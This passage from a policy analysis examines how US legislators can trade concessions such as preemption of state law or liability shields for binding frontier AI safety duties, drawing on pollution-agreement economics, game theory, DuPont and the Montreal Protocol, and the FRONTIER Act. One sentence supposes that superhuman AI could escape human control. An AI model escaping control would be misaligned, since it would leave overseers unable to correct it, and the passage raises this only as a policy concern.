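|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | $50 million | $400 million |
| Embedded evaluators | $100 million | $400 million |
| A 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research | $250 million | $300 million |
| The whole law | $400 million | $1,100 million |

If the whole law has a 50 per cent chance of passing without a deal, that chance is worth $550 million to the public on average. For $200 million, the legislator could instead get testing, reports and evaluators for certain, plus an 18-day wait. Together these are worth $860 million, if the cost and value of the wait rise in proportion to its length. The lab loses no more than it expected to lose without a deal, and the public gains because the legislator has kept the duties that give the most protection for their cost.

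In their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli concluded that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists when there is only one polluter. A stronger threat generally produces a stronger agreement, and a strong enough threat can produce the ideal one, though this isn't guaranteed.

An agreement can benefit both sides and still be weak. If the law had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the lab's $40 million would not even cover the full cost of testing and reports. The public would still do better with the agreement than with that chance of the law, but most of the danger would remain. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because opposition has blocked anything stronger. The White House accord of September fits this pattern,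 because the companies signed it with a president who had dismissed calls for regulation.

The pollution model needs one adjustment for AI, because Segerson and Miceli studied agreements that replace a law, whereas an AI company usually offers to support one. That support is worth a concession only if it would change votes. A legislator who already has the votes can enact all three duties without conceding anything to the company.

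### Adding a concession

A legislator can raise the lab's limit by offering something it wants. If a concession is worth $150 million to the lab and the threat is 50 per cent, the lab will accept duties costing up to $350 million:

Highest acceptable cost of a deal = p × L + K

K is the value of the concession to the company. In the example, the extra $150 million would lengthen the wait from 18 days to 72, which is worth another $180 million to the public. The legislator should offer the concession only if it costs the public less than $180 million. She can use K to work out how much to ask for, but not to decide whether to make the trade.

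K also depends on what the company could get without her. If the company thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning the same concession from someone else, her offer adds only $90 million, and the limit falls to $290 million. The company will discount the offer further if it doubts that the concession will last. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares voluntary agreements to reduce pollution in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and relates the kinds of agreement each country uses to how firmly its institutions let regulators commit themselves. One American Congress cannot stop the next from changing a law, so a company has reason to give less in return for what Congress promises.

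### What determines the threat

How much a company will concede depends on how serious it thinks the threat of regulation is, and legislators can only guess at that. In the United States the threat is probably about to grow. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But President Trump could veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. A law much stricter than he would accept may therefore be unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029.

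A member of the incoming majority who made a deal in December would get weaker terms than they could after the majority takes office. A company that expects the threat to grow has an incentive to settle early. But waiting also has a drawback for the legislator, because the labs will keep training more capable models in the meantime.

Companies can also reduce the threat themselves. For the lab in the example, cutting the law's chances by ten percentage points is worth $40 million, enough to pay for many campaign advertisements. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby competing to influence the legislature. The model still produces an agreement that leaves society better off, and does so more efficiently than the law would. But the model's lobbies oppose each other, whereas Anthropic helps fund the campaign for safeguards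 that would bind it. Withdrawing that money would also reduce the threat to Anthropic.

Voluntary safety measures can also weaken the threat of legislation, because a law seems less urgent when companies appear to be doing the work already. Legislators shouldn't discourage these measures, since they may protect the public in the meantime, but should remember that each one may make binding rules harder to obtain.

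The outcome also depends on how many companies negotiate. In the Segerson–Miceli model, as Segerson and Wu (2006) describe it, the regulator negotiates with a single company or an industry representative. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000) adds more companies and finds that the one with the most aggressive stance essentially determines the outcome. If every frontier developer had to sign an AI agreement, the most reluctant could hold out for weaker terms. A legislator can avoid this by seeking the support of one or two companies for a law that binds every developer.

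### Who goes first

Some concessions remove the threat that made the company willing to bargain. For example, a lab is under pressure when a state legislature might pass a strict law, and a federal law that overrides state law (preemption) ends that pressure.

Suppose the lab promises duties that cost $350 million in return for a concession worth $150 million. The lab receives the concession at once, but an agency needs two years to write the detailed duties. Once the pressure for a strict law has disappeared, the lab puts the chance of one at 10 per cent. It then has little reason to accept duties that cost more than $40 million, and it will lobby the agency to keep them below that amount.

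The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework specify preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the framework's duties depend.

If the duties take effect first, the company bears the risk that Congress will never grant the concession. The fairest solution is for both to take effect together, so that a delay to the duties also delays the concession.

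### Why rivals may want a common limit

A company may also support a limit on itself because the same limit would bind its competitors. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to each lab, taking into account profit, reputation and whatever concern it has about disaster:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
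| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a lab that fully trusts its rival to slow down still gains by racing.

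A penalty does solve it. If the government takes 2 from any lab that races, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth −1 instead of 1, so slowing is the better choice whatever the other lab does. Any penalty above 1 works if the government catches every lab that races. If it catches only half, the penalty must be above 2. SB 53's $1 million fines would hardly affect the choice if racing alone brought in an extra $100 million.

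The game changes if a lab that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a company with a reputation for recklessness. A lab that expects its rival to slow will then slow too, since 3 is more than 2. With these numbers, each lab slows if it thinks the other is more likely to slow than to race, and races if it thinks the other is more likely to race. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Labs in this position may need only reliable information about one another, which embedded evaluators could provide.

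Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies when all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that competition to be first can push companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. A company is more likely to cooperate if:

- it trusts the others to cooperate;
- it gains a lot when everyone cooperates;
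- it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- it gains little by taking advantage of the others;
- it suffers badly when nobody cooperates.

Anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, but the reverse is not true. A legislator who doesn't know which one the labs are in should therefore include a penalty. The labs' statements support both readings. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI does not know what standards its rivals follow, which is an assurance problem. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure universal compliance, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

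Experience in other industries also suggests that cooperation works better when backed by enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which an industry regulated itself. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects power plants, and most experts consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

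**Companies outside the deal.** A third developer, perhaps a Chinese company or an American one below the law's threshold, could keep racing and take customers from any lab that slows. If this lowers a slowing lab's payoff by 1, each lab gets 2 when both slow, and a lab that slows alone gets −1. The penalty must then be above 2 instead of 1. If the loss is more than 2, the labs do worse when both slow than when both race, and neither will support the limit.

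Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several companies. However, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) found that when an industry faces a tax for missing a shared target, some companies still have an incentive to join the agreement while others stay out. The leading AI labs might therefore accept a limit that does not cover every company, as long as the companies outside it are too far behind to take many customers. Those companies would narrow the gap with each generation of models, though, so a short delay would be easier to sustain than a long one.

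### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The best-known example of a company that came to support limits on its own product is DuPont, the American chemical company. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Over the next fourteen years DuPont went from fighting restrictions to promising to stop production:

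| Period | Pressure on the industry | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | American regulators moved against CFCs in spray cans | Opposed restrictions, but pledged to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat; looked for substitutes |
| 1980–1985 | The threat of wider regulation receded | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1986 | The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica revived calls for a phase-out | Supported an international limit on CFCs and resumed the research |
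| 1987 | Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which halved production of the main CFCs | Resisted cuts of that size, then backed the treaty |
| March 1988 | Scientists reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | Announced that it would stop making CFCs |

DuPont sold CFCs but also stood to profit from restrictions on them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain that CFCs had become a poor business. Their inflation-adjusted price had not risen for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could follow because the substitutes were hard to make. But customers would not pay for them while cheap CFCs were on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs.

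Maxwell and Briscoe also attribute DuPont's support for a treaty partly to the threat of regulation. By 1986, DuPont's environmental manager for the business believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. An international treaty would be slower and milder, and would bind DuPont's European rivals too. DuPont and other American producers had already lost about 20 per cent of the world market because the United States had limited spray cans and European governments had not. DuPont backed the treaty only after American officials assured it that the Europeans would gain no advantage.

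Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the idea that DuPont supported regulation because it had substitutes ready. Grist published his account in *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He says the industry accepted a mild limit in 1986 because of the scientific evidence, then "screamed bloody murder" when negotiators went further. The crucial breakthroughs on substitutes came after governments had agreed to halve production. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. His description matches an article that Maxwell co-wrote, although Maxwell and Briscoe's later paper says only that European companies feared such a breakthrough.

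A reply reproduced in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) calls Parson's claims "way overstated". It points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1988 the head of its Freon division, which made CFCs, openly described the market for substitutes as an opportunity.

Both sides are roughly right about the facts. A patented chemical can still be years from commercial production. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that in 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, which supports Parson on the timing. But DuPont did not need a finished product to expect to have one before its competitors. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the 1970s, and the more than $45 million it budgeted for 1989 was part of the largest such research effort in the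 industry.

Most important for bargaining, the accounts agree that DuPont stopped its research when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. Officials therefore needed to maintain the threat, which they could do without knowing whether DuPont's executives cared about the ozone layer.

Governments also refused to let DuPont set the terms. The company wanted 20 or 30 years to replace CFCs, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a phase-out within ten. *Du Pont*, a report by a campaign group, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The same year, Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on the remaining CFC sales. It also restricted HCFCs,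 less harmful substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand.

DuPont's help still mattered. Smith (1998) suggests that governments might not have signed the Montreal Protocol without assurances from companies like DuPont that substitutes were possible. The protocol has since halted 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

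The bargain also had drawbacks. Falkner calls the 1987 treaty a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, which governments had to strengthen repeatedly. Governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes, so they relied on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. The companies favored chemicals close to the ones they already made, and one of these, HFC-134a, turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas. Legislators who bargain over AI can avoid some of this dependence by funding public testing bodies like the UK's AISI. But their problem is harder in another way, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is as simply as officials could count tonnes of CFCs.

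### The case against bargaining

Some critics think governments should not negotiate with AI companies over safety at all. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, compared the labs' promises to Meta's in an opinion article just after the White House accord. Meta began to set up its own oversight schemes around 2018. Khan believes it mainly wanted to keep the government away, and she notes that jury trials have since revealed that it concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

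Khan was responding to Amodei's September essay, which she read as a plan for the companies to police themselves. In his November essay he asked for binding law, which answers part of her objection, but the rest of her argument still applies. She points out that laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices already apply to AI companies, and that courts can hold executives personally liable. She wants prosecutors and regulators to enforce those laws now in response to the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

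Officials can use existing law without offering companies anything in return. It also strengthens their position if they do negotiate, because a company facing lawsuits does worse without a deal. But existing law mostly acts after someone has been harmed. Askell and colleagues add that a disaster could cause more damage than a company or its insurer could pay for, so the prospect of a lawsuit would not deter the company enough.

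Karpf doesn't want the industry to design its own supervision, and he uses embedded evaluators as an example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, under threat of enormous fines. Without that pressure, he expects something more like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company and failed to stop its fraud. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

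Studies of pollution agreements give these worries some support. Hansen (1997) found that such agreements can leave society worse off, and that giving the legislature a veto reduces the risk without removing it. Hansen later reviewed actual cases and found evidence suggesting that governments may often choose agreements to hand the work to industry bodies, which are less sensitive than officials to criticism from environmental groups.

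A legislator can meet much of this objection by first deciding, with her staff and independent experts, what safety requires and who will enforce it, and then negotiating only over what the company gets for supporting the bill. In practice, it is hard to keep the safety decisions out of the negotiation, because the company knows the technology better than they do and will present every duty it dislikes as unworkable.

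The most fundamental objection to bargaining is that some risks should not be accepted in exchange for concessions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. If superhuman AI could escape human control, no national rulebook or waiting period would make it acceptable for a company to build it. The people at risk would also have had no say in the bargain.

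Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make a related argument about Amodei's plan. They say nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." If they are right, the values in the table above are badly wrong, because tests and evaluators would provide much less protection than a legislator expects.

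Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Whether he is right about that depends on what China would do and whether anyone could verify a ban.

A bill with little chance of passing can still affect a negotiation. If a ban would cost a lab $20 billion, a 1 per cent chance of it adds $200 million to what the lab would pay to avoid it, the same amount as a 50 per cent chance of the $400 million law. A legislator therefore gains leverage from the ban's supporters even if she opposes the ban. The supporters have reason to be wary of her, since a modest deal could persuade the public that Congress has dealt with the problem.

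### When to refuse a deal

A legislator should refuse to bargain if she can pass the rule without the company, or if she will soon be able to and the danger can wait. She should also refuse if the concession would harm the public more than the new duties would help it. When she estimates that benefit, she has to leave out anything the company already does or would have to do under existing law. For example, a lab's offer to publish the safety plan that California already makes it publish adds no benefit.

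A duty may be worth less than it appears if nobody can check whether the company has complied, or if it depends on a test that does not yet exist. The government could then make every concession it promised and get very little in return. A smaller deal that officials could enforce would be better, and no deal would also be better if the company won't agree to a smaller one.

It is also right to refuse a deal that would block a measure needed to prevent the danger. In the earlier example, an agreement worth $860 million to the public looked much better than an even chance of the whole law. But suppose the full 90-day wait would prevent a disaster and a shorter one would achieve nothing. Then a legislator who settled for 18 days would give up her chance of getting the part of the law that mattered most. She could still accept a deal on testing and reports if it left Congress free to add the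 wait later.

Finally, a legislator need not make concessions to a company in return for rules it has already asked for. Amodei has said that advocating for his five elements will be one of his top priorities, ideally as federal law that leaves states largely free to go further. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that Anthropic will in practice oppose strong bills. He notes that the only federal bill it has supported is its own October draft, which would also override some state AI laws. The draft thus sought a concession in return for weaker duties than the ones Amodei now requests without it. A legislator should open negotiations with the terms in Amodei's essay.

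## Trading limits on state law and liability for federal safety duties

AI companies ask Congress for preemption of state law more often than for any other concession. Preemption can set a federal ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress has, or a federal floor, which displaces only weaker state laws. If Congress required yearly safety audits, a state could still require them twice a year under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

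A federal ceiling is worth far more to a company than a floor, because the company can write one safety plan for one regulator and stop worrying about new rules from fifty state legislatures. A floor saves it little more than paperwork, since a company that meets the federal rule would already meet any weaker state rule.

Under a ceiling, states lose the power to respond when a new danger appears and Congress does nothing. People injured by an AI system may also lose access to evidence they need if the federal law overrides a state rule that would have forced the company to disclose it. Some proposals go further and protect companies from lawsuits directly.

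### The case for one national rule

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from businesses adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If faster adoption produced only half as much extra tax revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion.

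The $600 billion estimate is also for preempting state AI laws in general, so it isn't a valid estimate for a bill as narrow as the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The FRONTIER Act is aimed at frontier safety laws, and its official summary gives only three examples: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

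Those three laws don't conflict much, either. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, describes their disclosure requirements as substantially identical, so a single disclosure rule would save a frontier developer little today. A ceiling would mainly protect it from stricter state laws later.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflict on 1 December. He said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep their age verification rules, so it would not solve this problem. Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states. This argument is stronger for chatbot laws than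 for frontier model laws, because few small businesses could afford to train frontier models.

On 16 June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose a three-year freeze on state AI laws. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

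One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google. He told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law under the ordinary rule that federal law prevails when a company can't obey both.

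### How the price rose

Between July 2025 and November 2026, supporters of preemption made five main attempts to obtain it:

| Proposal | What industry would get | What it would owe | Duration | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States could not enforce their own AI laws | No federal safety duties | Ten years | 99 of 100 senators |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits against state AI laws; less broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | Nothing | No fixed term | EPIC; Colorado's attorney general |
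| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No state laws on how developers build AI models | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Three years, for the duties as well as the preemption | State legislators, unions, safety groups and some House Democrats |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects, plus emergency orders | No expiry date for preemption | Fiefia, whose own bill it would largely override |
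| Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Relief only from weaker state laws | More incident reporting; disclosure and audits of AI that helps build AI | Full text not yet public | The bill's Republican author has not agreed to it |

The moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them. According to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort, which would have cut funding to states that enforced AI regulations. Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, proposed the amendment that struck the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

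President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, as Butler pointed out, but he can make it expensive for a state to keep one. The pressure may have worked in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

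In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a national standard. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reported that the White House called for sweeping preemption of state law but opposed any new federal body to regulate AI. Its framework included protections for children and consumers, but no regulator for frontier models.

### The Great American AI Act

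The first proposal to offer substantial safety duties in exchange came on 4 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part.

Their draft covered frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors with full access to company records would check these developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would oversee the scheme.

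Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. State officials have limited power to improve a poor safety plan. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory document, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the Illinois law, companies pay their own auditors, so the auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency with the power to write rules could set minimum standards for the plans and bar auditors with conflicts of interest.

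He still thought the draft would do more harm than good because of the powers it would take from the states. It would have overridden any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No earlier preemption law uses that phrase, so it was unclear how broadly courts would read it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

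Bullock's remedy was "one-to-one" preemption. States would give up their audit, disclosure and incident-reporting rules for frontier models, and the federal government would set strong rules on the same subjects. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of AI safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral.

Other opponents objected to the trade itself. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said preemption would be a "generational mistake". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, rejected any attempt to restrict states (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Two technology trade groups backed the draft, but the leaders of a House commission on AI, including California Democrat Ted Lieu, said it could not be a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American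 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

### What Section 9 would override

In July the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The safety part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which came close to the exchange Bullock had suggested. Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases. California's law on training data would probably survive, unless a court decided it was really about catastrophic risk.

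Companies would also face stricter federal control. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model without first asking a judge, a step Anthropic's draft would require. An initial order would last up to 45 days, and violating it could cost $10 million a day. In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

But the state powers that the bill removes don't match the duties it creates. The duties depend on a developer's size, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

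| Developer | Main federal duties on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Has trained such a model | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The above, plus a published safety plan and a yearly audit |
| Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The above, plus continuing review by a licensed verifier |

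The bar on state law covers all four rows. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could make it report an incident involving catastrophic risk. Officials could widen this gap later, since the bill lets them raise the thresholds by regulation without returning any power to the states.

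States could also lose their audit laws months or years before a licensed federal verifier examined anyone. Section 9 has no start date of its own and no expiry date. Federal officials would have 180 days to write minimum standards for safety plans and rules for licensing verifiers, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

Even the word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California might argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligation, because developers were already complying with it when Congress acted. Trahan's office plainly intends to override SB 53, but a court would start with the text. Congress could prevent that lawsuit by naming the state laws it means to replace.

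The bill does leave states a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules, although a lawsuit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

### What the election changed

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a new outline that made the federal rules a minimum states could exceed, rather than a limit on state law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which one of Amodei's five elements addresses.

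In June, Trahan needed Republicans even to get a hearing. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will decide which bills reach the floor, so she no longer has to offer preemption to get a bill considered in the House. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework.

She may still have to make concessions for something else. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A floor could therefore pass the House easily but get no further, and its opponents would then offer their votes in exchange for a ceiling.

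The election also made a ceiling more valuable to the companies. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, so strict state laws are now more likely. Congress, meanwhile, has less reason to agree to a ceiling. In the earlier bargaining formula, the concession K is worth more, and companies are less likely to get it from anyone else. If Democrats do agree to a ceiling, they should be able to get far more for it than Trahan did in June.

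They can also wait, since the state laws remain in force without a federal law. But a state may not be able to stop a dangerous model whose developer is elsewhere, and the federal government would lack the emergency power during the delay.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July and no further action as of September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan was still reworking the bill at the start of December. If it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

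The rewrite also leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state law gives companies ten days to report an incident when the federal rule allows fifteen, but covers fewer kinds of incident. If courts must compare whole laws, companies can challenge almost any state law. Congress could avoid much of this by having courts compare one duty at a time and uphold any state duty that a company can obey along with the federal one.

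### Anthropic's clause and Amodei's floor

Anthropic's own draft bill, which became public in October, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers the same three areas. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor.

The two positions may be compatible, since "mainly" allows exceptions and Anthropic could say these three subjects are the exceptions. But these subjects are also the core of the frontier safety laws states have passed so far, so a floor that excluded them would leave states free to go further mostly where they have not yet acted.

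Amodei may instead have changed his mind, or Anthropic may have adjusted to the election. By the time he published his essay, Trahan had replaced her ceiling with a floor, so he was giving up something Anthropic had become less likely to get. The essay is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but a legislator can still use it to ask Anthropic to replace the clause in its own draft with a floor and to send the new wording to every office that received the old one. If Anthropic wants to keep a ceiling for the three subjects, it should have to say so and offer something in return.

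### Protection from lawsuits

A company that files one report instead of three saves money, and the public loses nothing if the one report is as good. Protection from lawsuits also saves the company money, but most of it is money that injured people would have received. If a carelessly released model helped thieves take $2 billion from bank customers, a liability shield would leave the customers to bear the loss and give the developer less reason to be careful next time.

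Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House later that year, made the most developed case for such a trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His scheme works as follows:

1. A government body licenses private organisations that set safety standards for AI. They must be technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one. The organisation certifies the developer and audits it regularly.
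3. While certified, the developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private organisation can withdraw a certificate, and the government can withdraw the organisation's licence if it has been lax.

The arrangement appeals to legislators because it would give companies a reason to volunteer for oversight. That reason would be strongest for the developers with the most to fear from lawsuits, presumably those with the most dangerous models. Private organisations could also update their technical standards faster than a legislature could.

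The weakness is that developers would choose their own regulator, so an organisation could win clients by being lax, as Bullock fears auditors will in Illinois. Ball relies on the government to withdraw a lax organisation's licence, but officials might hesitate because this could remove several major labs' legal protection at once. Assigning regulators to developers at random, as Anthropic's June framework suggested for evaluators, would reduce the problem.

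California took up a similar idea in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. An early version from 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in 2026.

Legislators elsewhere who want to copy it should first check what effect a certificate has in court under the signed text, not rely on summaries of the early bill. A law can treat a certificate as evidence that the developer was careful, which a jury may weigh against other evidence. It can make the court presume that the developer was careful unless the injured person proves otherwise. Or it can let the certificate end the case. Each of these is much worse for the injured person than the one before, because the evidence of carelessness is usually inside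 the company.

Each of these also depends on the quality of the audit behind the certificate. Another California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry helps the public find out who the auditors are, but not whether they apply good standards. It might survive Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, because that section overrides duties on developers but not on auditors.

Amodei thinks following the rules should not shield a company from liability. This is close to American negligence law, under which obeying a safety regulation counts in a company's favor but usually doesn't settle the case. It also fits Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, an Illinois liability shield bill that OpenAI backed. A legislator negotiating over liability can therefore hold Anthropic to the position it took on that bill.

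Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's "willful misconduct". The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct under the bill's definition, which comes from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The official summary of the bill doesn't mention this immunity.

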